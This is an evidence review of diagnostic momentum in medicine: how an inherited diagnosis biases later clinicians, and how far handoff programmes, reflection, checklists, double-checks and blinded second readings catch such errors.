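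The study with the strongest design had the least encouraging result. *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. The units started a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times, so those still waiting could be compared with those that had begun. Staff followed the handoff steps significantly more often in the 445 handoffs observed after the change than in the 396 before it. But the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days in both periods, and the types of harm did not change.

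The interval around that result runs from a 26 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase, so the programme may still have had a moderate benefit. The 30 per cent reduction from 2014 falls just outside it. The programme may also help less in intensive care, where staff watch each patient closely and can notice a problem that the handoff left out. On an ordinary ward at night, a doctor covering many patients depends more on what the previous shift passed on.

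## How an inherited diagnosis changes what the next clinician looks for

A night doctor who has heard only "gastritis" may ask the 60-year-old man what he ate but not whether the pain spreads to his arm. If the pain eases after an antacid, the doctor may blame the stomach and see little reason to keep looking, although heart pain can also come and go. The doctor's note will then mention the meal, the antacid and the relief. The next reader will find support for gastritis that the doctor gathered only because a colleague had already suggested that diagnosis.

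Researchers have studied most of these steps, usually in experiments with written cases or simulated patients.

### How a suggestion changes the reading of evidence

Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists films with short clinical histories. For the hard-to-read films, the researchers invented histories that suggested either bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, or a normal chest. The invented history changed both the diagnosis and the features the radiologists reported seeing. A colleague who read such a report would probably take the features as support for the diagnosis, even though the history had influenced both.

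*Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* describes a similar effect in written cases. 102 physicians read three scenarios, each with two competing diagnoses and opening information that favoured one of them. They then rated findings that favoured neither. For comparison, another 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, without a scenario.

Physicians who already leaned towards a diagnosis tended to read neutral findings as support for it, and the stronger their belief, the more they did so. A doctor who does this can grow more confident with each irrelevant result. Physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted the findings less. When the researchers then presented evidence against the favoured diagnosis, 56 per cent of the physicians who had leaned towards it stayed with it.

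A misleading clue may also make people read less carefully. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases. Each case appeared in three versions, with a misleading detail at the beginning, at the end or not at all. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis of the liver, and the misleading detail was his past surgery for prostate cancer, which could suggest that the cancer had returned.

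The students' average accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the beginning. They also read about 11 per cent faster when the detail came first, but not significantly faster when it came last. Al Essa and colleagues interpret the faster reading as a direct measurement of premature closure, but acknowledge that students who were only looking for confirmation might also read faster. The students were instructed to work quickly and were told that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

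### Anchoring and confirmation bias

Some of this is closer to confirmation bias, which means looking for evidence that supports a belief and discounting evidence against it, but doctors often call all of it anchoring. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that experiments on diagnosis often confuse the two.

In their account, even irrelevant information can anchor a person when it comes first, since random numbers can shift people's estimates. Confirmation bias affects which questions a person asks next and how they interpret the answers. An anchored doctor might hear that the man's pain spreads to his arm and become only slightly less sure of gastritis. A doctor with confirmation bias might never ask whether the pain spreads, or might attribute the arm pain to how the man slept.

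Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment to separate anchoring from confirmation bias. Some doctors would receive a meaningless clue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a suggested diagnosis. Half of each group would write down their own suspicions before receiving the clue, and half afterwards. If even the meaningless clue shifted diagnoses, that would point to anchoring. The researchers could also record which tests each doctor ordered, because a doctor who orders only tests that could support the suggestion is showing confirmation bias.

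The distinction between anchoring and confirmation bias affects the choice of remedy. Martínez and Martínez think a delay, or a rule that doctors must consider several diagnoses at the start, may be enough to counter anchoring. For confirmation bias, they recommend deliberately searching for contrary evidence, which takes more effort. This is an opinion paper, and they have not tested their claims experimentally.

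The two biases probably also affect later readers differently. An anchored doctor may still write down the arm pain, so a colleague can weigh it properly. If the doctor never asked about it, the notes contain nothing for the colleague to reconsider.

### Heart failure on the triage note

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for these effects in 108,019 real emergency department visits at US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and arrived short of breath. Their breathlessness could have come from heart failure or from a pulmonary embolism, the lung clot that the man with "PE" never had.

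Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, based on what the patient said. In 4.1 per cent of visits, the entry named heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). Every patient already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so mentioning it added little to the medical history. It mainly suggested that heart failure explained the breathlessness that day.

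The researchers compared visits to the same physician. They adjusted for the severity of the heart failure and for signs of clot risk, such as an earlier clot, cancer, recent surgery and a fast heartbeat. They left out patients who had recently filled a prescription for blood thinners.

| Outcome after adjustment | Heart failure named | Heart failure not named | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
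|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | +15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Lung clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

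The last row shows that clots were about equally common in both groups within 30 days, including those found during the visit. If nurses had named heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have a clot, clots should have been less common in that group. Ly and colleagues therefore infer that the label delayed the diagnosis of clots that were already there.

The interval around the 30-day figure is wide enough that the labelled patients may have had about a fifth fewer clots. Even a difference that large would not obviously justify testing them a third less often. The inference also assumes that a clot present at the visit would keep causing breathlessness until someone found it. Some of the later clots may have formed after the patient went home.

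The evidence for less testing is much firmer than the evidence for delayed diagnosis. Before adjustment, 0.05 per cent of the labelled patients, or about two out of roughly 4,400, had a clot diagnosed during the visit. At the other group's rate, there would have been about eleven. The gap in testing, by contrast, amounts to more than 200 patients.

Ly and colleagues offer other explanations. Patients who told the nurse that their heart failure was getting worse may have told the physician the same thing, and the physician may have relied on the patient rather than the note. In that case, an inherited diagnosis still influenced the physician, but changing the triage form would not help. The groups may also have differed in ways the database did not record, such as whether patients were coughing up blood or had swollen legs, or whether the nurse knew a patient as a regular visitor with worsening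 heart failure.

The researchers think anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis. Even without the label, physicians found only about a fifth of the eventual clots during the visit. The study does not show whether the delays harmed anyone, and its patients were nearly all men, with an average age of 72.

### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated emergency

Researchers cannot ethically give doctors wrong diagnoses for real patients, so *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) used a mannequin with a pulse, visible breathing and a loudspeaker in its head. An experienced physician spoke through it as a 49-year-old man having a heart attack. Medical students and physicians in Switzerland examined the mannequin one at a time, with a nurse who helped only on request.

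When a participant asked why he had come, the patient said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and the doctor had sent him to hospital urgently. In one version the doctor had called it only an emergency, in another a heart attack, and in a third a pulmonary embolism. After that, the patient gave every participant the same scripted answers, and only when asked. The answers suggested a heart problem. The pain was pressing, spread to his left elbow and neck, and did not change with his breathing. He had none of the leg swelling or pain that might accompany a clot.

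| Participants | Diagnosis they heard | Correct final diagnosis | Correct diagnosis or ordered a full heart tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 48 of 52 (92%) | 51 of 52 (98%) |
| Students | Heart attack (correct) | 49 of 52 (94%) | 50 of 52 (96%) |
| Students | Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 14 of 52 (27%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |
| Physicians | None | 20 of 21 (95%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Physicians | Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |

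The scoring was lenient, because a participant who mentioned a heart attack as one possibility counted as correct. Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis also had five minutes instead of four, to give them time to question it. Even so, 31 of the 52 misled students and 6 of the 23 misled physicians gave pulmonary embolism as their final answer. The physicians' rate is 26 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives 19 per cent.

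The wrong diagnosis also changed the tests and treatment. Of the misled students, 22 ordered a D-dimer, a blood test for clots, compared with none in the group given no diagnosis. Only 4 misled students requested troponin, compared with 14 in the other group, and only 1 gave aspirin, an early treatment for a heart attack, compared with 9. Misled physicians similarly ordered more clot tests and gave less heart medicine.

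The misled students did little to check the diagnosis they were given. They typically asked seven questions, as many as students who had heard no diagnosis, but only one was about the symptoms or risk factors of a clot. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to reach the right answer. Students who had listed these symptoms in a questionnaire beforehand were no more likely to ask about them, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain the problem.

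All but two of the misled physicians either named the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram (ECG), which would probably have revealed it. Because doctors order an ECG for almost everyone with chest pain, the test can catch a heart attack even when they have named the wrong disease.

The result for physicians is less certain than the one for students. Meyer and colleagues planned to recruit about 80 physicians but stopped after 44 because the difference was already large enough. Trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate the effect. The experiment also used only one disease and one wrong diagnosis.

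### A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter

In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) found no such loss of accuracy. They asked medical interns in the Netherlands to diagnose six invented patients from family doctors' referral letters. For each intern, two letters gave only the main complaint, two added the correct diagnosis and two added a plausible wrong one, such as appendicitis for a patient with a twisted ovary.

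The researchers analysed the answers of 39 interns. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The interns' confidence and the time they took also did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

But interns did consider fewer diagnoses when the letter suggested one. They listed an average of 1.85 alternatives when the letter suggested nothing, 1.52 when it gave a correct diagnosis and 1.42 when it gave a wrong one. The researchers collected these lists only after the interns had diagnosed all six patients, to avoid prompting them to reconsider. Staal and colleagues point out that doctors can return to an alternative more easily if they have already thought of it. A shorter list may therefore cause harm later, when the illness develops unexpectedly or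 another doctor takes over with only the note to rely on.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results:

- **Task:** The referral letters already contained the evidence. In the simulator, participants had to ask for it, and a wrong diagnosis could stop them from asking.
- **Time:** The interns worked at their own pace, on their own phones or laptops, and spent about two minutes on a case. The simulator participants had a patient in severe pain and a few minutes to examine him.
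- **Difficulty:** Nearly everyone could recognise the simulated heart attack without help. The interns scored only 0.46 without a suggestion, so a wrong one had less accuracy to take away.
- **Sample size:** A rough calculation from the spread of the interns' scores suggests that the study could have missed a fall of about 10 percentage points. It would probably have detected a fall as large as the physicians' 30 points, and almost certainly one like the students' 65.

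Staal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that inexperienced doctors reason more analytically and so notice when a suggestion does not fit. The simulator results count against this, because the students there were also inexperienced and the wrong diagnosis misled them far more often than it misled the physicians.

The results for individual letters also show how much chance could matter. All 12 interns who read the heart failure case without a suggested diagnosis got it right, but only 11 of the 16 who were given the correct diagnosis did. Chance is a simpler explanation because there were so few answers per case, though a correct suggestion could conceivably have led some interns away from the right diagnosis.

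Two experiments with more experienced doctors suggest that access to the written case does not by itself protect doctors from accepting a wrong diagnosis. In *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (2012), van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues asked 24 residents to accept or reject suggested diagnoses for six written cases. The residents accepted about 74 per cent of the correct suggestions and 53 per cent of the wrong ones.

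In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), the same team then tested whether residents learn to trust or distrust a source. Half of the 38 residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. They had 75 seconds per case. The order made no significant difference to how often they accepted suggestions, so four wrong suggestions in a row did not make residents noticeably more sceptical of the next one. They may not have realised that the earlier suggestions were wrong.

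The residents accepted 52 per cent of wrong suggestions according to the paper's text, or about 41 per cent if calculated from its average scores. Either figure is high, given that 15 similar doctors who diagnosed the same patients without any suggestion were right about 82 per cent of the time.

A reviewer who sees only a summary may be worse off than the interns or the simulator participants. If the summary's writer believed the wrong diagnosis, the summary may leave out the findings that contradict it, and the reviewer may have no patient to ask.

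### When it makes sense to trust an earlier diagnosis

A colleague's diagnosis is evidence, because the colleague may have examined the patient before treatment hid the signs or may have known the patient for years. The residents studied by van den Berge and colleagues accepted many wrong suggestions, but the researchers still think ignoring suggestions would be unwarranted, because most are probably correct in practice. In Fribourg, about nine in ten emergency diagnoses were confirmed at discharge, though by a lenient standard.

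How reliable suggestions must be depends on how well the reader would do without them. Let *g* be the accuracy gained from a correct suggestion and *l* the accuracy lost from a wrong one. If a share *p* of suggestions is correct, they help on average when *p × g* is greater than *(1 − p) × l*, that is, when *p* is greater than *l ÷ (g + l)*.

The simulator trial with students provides figures for this calculation, and so does a second experiment. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues tested 90 medical students in Berlin on six simulated patients with breathlessness. Some of the students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the correct one for only half of the patients.

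| Experiment | Correct without help | Correct with good help | Correct with bad help | Share of help that must be good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, one suggested diagnosis | 92% | 94% | 27% | 97% |
| Kämmer and colleagues, list of 17 diagnoses | 49% | 75% | 43% | 19% |

The students in the simulator hardly needed help, because they were 92 per cent accurate alone. If nine in ten suggestions had been correct, their accuracy would have averaged 87.5 per cent. The students in Berlin often did not know the answer, so even a poor list was worth having. A list that leaves out the right diagnosis is also less misleading than a colleague who names the wrong one.

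The calculation counts all mistakes as equally serious and leaves out the time that a correct diagnosis saves, which matters in a crowded emergency department. Students who heard the correct diagnosis in the simulator typically asked five questions instead of seven, with no loss of accuracy.

Trust in a diagnosis becomes an error when a reader gives it more weight than the evidence supports, which can easily happen when several notes repeat it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient's symptoms alone make gastritis and a heart problem equally likely, and that a doctor who examines the patient is four times as likely to write "gastritis" if it is the cause as if it is not. One such note raises the odds of gastritis to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If two more doctors examine the patient independently and agree, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or more than 98 per cent. If they only copy the first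 note, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The record looks the same in both cases, so reasonable trust in colleagues can produce diagnostic momentum.

An earlier diagnosis should count for less when the new doctor has better evidence than the old one, or when the patient does not respond to treatment as expected. In the simulator, the family doctor had only spoken to the patient by phone, so participants who accepted "pulmonary embolism" preferred a diagnosis made without an examination to what they could find out at the bedside. It makes sense to check even a diagnosis that is probably right when the alternative is a heart attack and the check is an ECG that takes minutes.

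### Warnings, checklists and reflection

The simplest remedy is to warn doctors that they might be misled, but this did not improve accuracy in the test that *Misleading one detail* (2009) describes. In the test, 51 senior doctors in internal medicine at a large teaching hospital each read ten short cases that contained one misleading detail. They gave a wrong diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent when the researchers removed the detail. The warning may have failed because it was general and did not identify which detail to doubt.

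A more specific instruction worked better. The researchers asked doctors to identify the detail that had led them to their diagnosis, then to propose another diagnosis disregarding that detail. This cut the error rate by nearly half, but doctors still made more errors than when the case didn't include the detail. A doctor who inherited a diagnosis of gastritis would apply the instruction by asking, "What would I think if nobody had said gastritis?"

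The experiment favored the method because every case contained a false lead. On a ward, the detail that guides a doctor is usually sound, and a doctor who sets it aside may replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. To learn how often that happens, researchers would need to test the method on cases with reliable leads too.

General checklists have done less well. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one called SLOW, which doctors use to consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Among 76 students and doctors, those who used it solved an average of 2.8 of ten cases, compared with 3.1 for those who did not. In a case designed to produce diagnostic momentum, about nine in ten people answered wrongly, with no significant difference between the groups.

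The checklist did not even slow people down significantly. Yet doctors who tried it in separate interviews liked it and felt it improved their thinking, so users' approval is a poor guide to whether such a tool works. The trial may have missed a modest benefit, because most of the 300 people who started gave up or gave unusable answers, leaving fewer than the roughly 168 participants the researchers wanted.

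In Berlin, Kämmer and colleagues also asked one group of students to write down and rank the diagnoses they were considering. Their accuracy was 53 per cent, not significantly better than the 49 per cent among students who gave only a final answer. The list of 17 diagnoses helped only when it included the right one. Students with a list spent longer on each patient but did not order more tests or more relevant ones. They were also more confident than those without a list, even when the right diagnosis was missing from it, so a checklist can falsely reassure someone who has made the wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told these students that the right diagnosis might be missing.

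Deliberate reflection takes more work. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor first reads the case and gives a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and any expected findings that are missing. The doctor then proposes alternative diagnoses and does the same for each. For the man with "gastritis", the doctor would write down that the pain spreads to his arm and explain how gastritis could cause that.

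The same paper cites two reviews that place deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnosis, but Kämmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which guided reflection had no effect on medical students' accuracy.

Some of the support for reflection also comes from research on a different problem. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) examines whether structured reanalysis counteracts doctors' tendency to overestimate the chance of a disease because they have recently seen a case of it. Health Imaging's *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy* reports that the researchers concluded reflection may counter such biases and called for tests in practice. Reflection might also help against a colleague's wrong diagnosis, but a doctor can reflect only on the findings in hand, which will not include the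 man's arm if nobody asked about it.

Researchers disagree about whether better knowledge would protect doctors from misleading information. Al Essa and colleagues say that in their earlier experiments, such information had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. In the simulator, however, misled students who reached the right diagnosis had scored no better on the knowledge tests than misled students who did not. Those tests asked about typical symptoms and heart rhythms, and may not have measured knowledge of what distinguishes similar diseases.

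Reflection and checklists both rely on doctors to find fault with an explanation they already accept, which is one reason hospitals also use a second person's review. Ly and colleagues suggest showing the doctor the patient's symptoms first, instead of a diagnosis. This would have done little harm to their patients, because the heart failure was already on record. Leaving a suggested diagnosis out of a referral letter could do more harm. Half of the interns who received the correct suggestion of a twisted ovary made the diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 12 who read only "abdominal pain".

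## When a second reviewer catches the error

A second reviewer starts out uncommitted to the first doctor's diagnosis, but can lose that advantage immediately if a colleague begins by naming the diagnosis. Hospitals and researchers have tried several forms of second review, which differ in what the reviewer learns first.

| Form of review | What the reviewer gets first | What comes next | Independent? |
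|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check between emergency physicians | A colleague's account, including the suspected diagnosis | Answers to questions | No |
| Primed double-check of a medicine | The drug or dose, from a colleague | The chart and the medicine | No |
| Independent double-check of a medicine | The chart and the medicine | The colleague's result | Yes |
| Second opinion at referral | Usually a letter with a presumed diagnosis | The patient and new tests | No |
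| Unblinded second reading of a scan | The images and the first reader's decision | Arbitration, if the readers disagree | No |
| Blinded second reading of a scan | The images alone | Arbitration, if the readers disagree | Yes |
| Peer network | The case | The average of colleagues' estimates | At first |
| Patients reading their own notes | Their own experience | The doctor's account | Yes |

Nobody knows the total number of errors on a real ward, so researchers there usually count the errors that remain after a review. To measure a catch rate directly, they need to know how many errors there were to catch, for example by planting them in a simulation.

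### Cross-checking between emergency physicians

Emergency patients often see only one senior doctor, with no ward round or staff meeting where a colleague might object. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes the group's earlier study in French emergency departments, which found only one protective factor, the involvement of a second physician. The group then planned a randomised trial, CHARMED, in six urban teaching hospitals.

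Three times a day, a research technician paired up the physicians on duty. Each described all their current patients to the other, giving the complaint, main findings, test results, treatment, suspected diagnosis and plan. The colleague then commented. Every department did this for one ten-day period and worked as usual for another, in random order.

The protocol includes two sample conversations. In one, a physician describes a man with flank pain and a history of kidney stones, and the colleague replies, "OK. Next patient?" In the other, a physician says a breathless woman probably has a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The colleague asks for her clinical findings, learns her temperature is 38.2 °C, and suggests antibiotics and a steroid. The question improves her treatment, but the colleague accepts the diagnosis in both conversations.

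*Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) reports results for a random sample of 1,680 patients. Reviewers who did not know which period a chart came from found adverse events in 54 of 840 patients with cross-checking (6.4 per cent) and 90 of 840 without it (10.7 per cent). The trial's definition of "adverse event" included near misses, meaning errors without harm.

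| Outcome | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Patients per event avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All adverse events | 40% (12% to 59%) | 24 |
| Near misses | 47% (15% to 67%) | 37 |
| Preventable serious events | 29% (−18% to 57%) | 83, but the reduction could be due to chance |

This is good evidence that cross-checking reduces errors, and weaker evidence that it reduces harm. Cross-checking also takes little time. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports a median of nine minutes for a session covering seven patients. With two doctors present, that is about two and a half minutes of doctors' time per patient, or roughly an hour for each event avoided if they discuss each patient once.

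The colleague's comments may not explain the whole improvement. When Freund and colleagues counted only patients whose cases had actually been cross-checked, the rate of adverse events was not significantly lower than among control patients. The cross-checked patients were sicker, which may have hidden a benefit. But doctors who expect to present their patients every few hours may also take more care beforehand. The researchers anticipated this and kept a technician in the department during both periods, but the technician interrupted the doctors in only one of them.

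The trial's main results do not show how often a colleague overturned a wrong diagnosis. According to ACEP Now, errors in managing sepsis accounted for more than 40 per cent of the preventable serious events. A colleague can notice a missing antibiotic from a two-sentence summary, as long as it mentions the fever. Noticing a wrong diagnosis is probably harder, because the doctor presenting the case has chosen which findings to mention.

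### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the chart without first hearing what the other nurse thinks it is. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 millilitres of paracetamol" and the second checks whether that is correct.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses checked 36 of these independently (1.0 per cent), did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent), and did an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

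A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the doses then compared each dose with the child's chart. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. Many were minor, but about one double-checked dose in nine had an error that could have caused moderate or serious harm. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check (interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a modest benefit remains possible. But the checks were expensive. Each took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding that nurse, and the researchers put the annual cost at about 2.7 million Australian dollars.

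Double-checks did seem to help when nurses chose to do them. For 1,577 lower-risk doses, such as vitamins and creams, a second check was optional, and nurses asked for one 416 times. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often. The doses they had checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Only seven of these checks were independent, so a primed check may still be useful when a nurse asks for it because of a specific doubt. But nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful in other ways.

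In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explained why a full check seemed pointless when the dose had not changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Doctors who copy yesterday's note make the same assumption. The researchers thought that primed checks, in which the second nurse already knew what to expect, were a performance to get the two signatures the hospital required. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found more practical obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They also warn that a documented check was not necessarily independent. Someone who later audits the chart can't tell from the two names whether it was.

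Because independent checks are rare on wards, the best evidence about them comes from simulations. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Westbrook and colleagues report that most pairs missed the planted errors, though 7 of the 21 pairs told to double-check found them, compared with 2 of the 22 told to single-check. Some second nurses made things worse by reassuring a colleague who had correctly raised a concern or by hurrying them along.

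In a larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines under both checking rules. The researchers planted 640 errors.

| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

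The second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines. It clearly helped experienced nurses but not newer ones, whose small decline could be due to chance. Newer nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when they worked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers call this social loafing, making less effort because somebody else shares the task. Even if a hospital stops the first nurse from telling the second what to expect, the first may still check less carefully because a second check is coming.

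That trial compared independent checks with single ones, so it does not show how much of the benefit would remain if the second checker were primed. It also measured errors caught in a simulation, and evidence about harm is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies of widely varying quality, and Westbrook and colleagues note that no earlier study had examined harm from medicines. A later audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error was harmful. But it examined only errors that had already happened, so it cannot show how many the checks prevented.

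### Second opinions at referral

A specialist usually knows what the referring family doctor suspects, but can also question the patient, order tests and take more time. In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, Van Such, Lohr and Beckman (2017) reviewed the records of patients whom primary care clinicians had referred for help with a diagnosis, comparing the presumed diagnosis at referral with the specialist's final one. The two differed substantially in about a fifth of cases.

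Clinicians refer patients for diagnostic help when they are unsure, so the sample contains an unusual number of difficult cases, and its error rate does not mean that a fifth of all primary care diagnoses are wrong. Suppose a practice makes 1,000 diagnoses, refers 100 of the patients, and hears that 20 of those diagnoses were wrong. The known errors are 2 per cent of all diagnoses, and nobody has checked the other 900.

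Those 900 patients matter most for diagnostic momentum. A doctor who is confident of "gastritis" has no reason to ask a cardiologist, so the mistakes that seem most settled are the least likely to reach a second reviewer. Referral works well when a doctor has doubts, but catching an error that everyone has accepted requires a review that happens whether or not anyone doubts the diagnosis.

Research on skin biopsies gives some support for reviewing every case. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* used 240 pigmented skin lesions to compare rules for when pathologists should get a second opinion. Misclassification was lowest when every lesion got a second opinion and all the reviewers had specialist training in skin pathology, and highest when all the reviewers were general pathologists. Even the best arrangement did not reduce misclassification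 substantially. More opinions are of limited use when the slide itself is ambiguous, and pathologists still disagreed about very early melanomas under every rule.

The cost of a second opinion is harder to state than the cost of a nurse's check. Van Such and colleagues found that care cost more when the specialist substantially changed the diagnosis than when the specialist confirmed or refined it. Difficult illnesses probably explain some of the difference, and a new diagnosis often leads to new treatment. The study shows how often diagnoses changed, but it does not establish that patients did better. The researchers also treated the specialist's diagnosis as correct, so a mistake made by both clinicians would count as agreement.

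### Blinded and unblinded readings of mammograms

Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, but only some hide the first reader's decision from the second. This difference is close to a natural experiment on reviewer independence. When radiologists read a colleague's earlier report before looking at the new images, they tend to repeat its conclusion. Smith named this "alliterative error" in 1967.

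In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the screening of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. Two readers each decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a third reader or a group settled disagreements. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second reader and showed only the word "Entered".

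| Outcome | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagreed when the first wanted a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| All screened women in whom the programme found cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |

Second readers who could see the first reader's decision to recall were more likely to agree with it. A decision not to recall had no such influence. In those cases, the second reader recalled about 2.3 per cent of women attending their first screening, whether blinded or not. Perhaps a recall prompts the second reader to search for whatever the first one saw, whereas "no recall" is the usual result and gives the reader little information.

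The extra agreement matters because disagreements go to arbitration, where someone looks at the images again. If the second reader simply follows the first, the woman usually goes straight to more tests. First readers wanted to recall 39,407 women at unblinded readings, so the difference of 5.6 percentage points amounts to about 2,200 cases that would otherwise have gone to arbitration.

The effect on women was small, and blinding may not account for all of it. When the second reader was blinded, the programme recalled about 20 fewer women per 10,000 screened, with no significant difference in cancers found. But first readers, who decided before the second reader did, also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, by 0.26 percentage points. The gap among second readers was 0.45 points, so more than half of it may reflect differences between centres, such as more experienced staff. Six centres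 that used both methods had similar results, which makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole gap.

A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues summarise found a different benefit from blinding. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. It detected 83 per cent of cancers with blinded readings and 76 per cent with unblinded ones, but blinding also increased recalls of women who turned out to be healthy (from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent). Blinding therefore led to more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England, partly because the programmes handled disagreement differently. The Dutch gain must have come largely from cancers that the first reader had missed. The English readers' behaviour does not explain this gain, because seeing "no recall" did not make second readers in England less likely to recall a woman.

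The extra work and false alarms from reading everything twice are easier to calculate. Another Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, covered 99,013 screenings. The first readers found 616 cancers, and blinded second readers found another 82. The second readers also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer. Finding each extra cancer therefore took about 1,200 additional readings and led to between six and seven false alarms.

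These studies measured errors caught and unnecessary recalls, not deaths. Cooper and colleagues point out that cancers found only by a second reader tend to be smaller and less aggressive. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble. Hiding the first reader's decision takes almost no extra effort when two people are already reading, so the case for blinding is stronger than the case for adding a second reader.

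### Judging alone, then seeing colleagues' estimates

A reviewer who never learns what colleagues think cannot benefit from their knowledge. One solution is for each clinician to commit to a judgement before seeing the others'. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* with 2,941 US clinicians, who used a phone app to assess written cases in groups of 40.

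In the first round, each clinician read the case alone, estimated the patient's risk from 0 to 100 per cent, and chose a treatment. In the second and third rounds, clinicians in the network groups saw the average estimate of four anonymous colleagues, but not the treatments those colleagues had chosen, and could change their own answers. Clinicians in the control groups also had three rounds but saw nobody else's estimates.

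One of the seven cases in the supplement to *Experimental Evidence for Structured Information-Sharing Networks Reducing Medical Errors* closely resembles that of the man with "gastritis". A 54-year-old smoker has burning chest pain that eases after an antacid. His chest X-ray and routine blood tests, including troponin, are normal. Under the guideline, he has a 13 per cent risk of a serious heart problem within six weeks and should stay for repeat tests. In another case, a cardiologist has started treating a confused 76-year-old woman or man for a possible heart attack, and the right answer is to stop the treatment.

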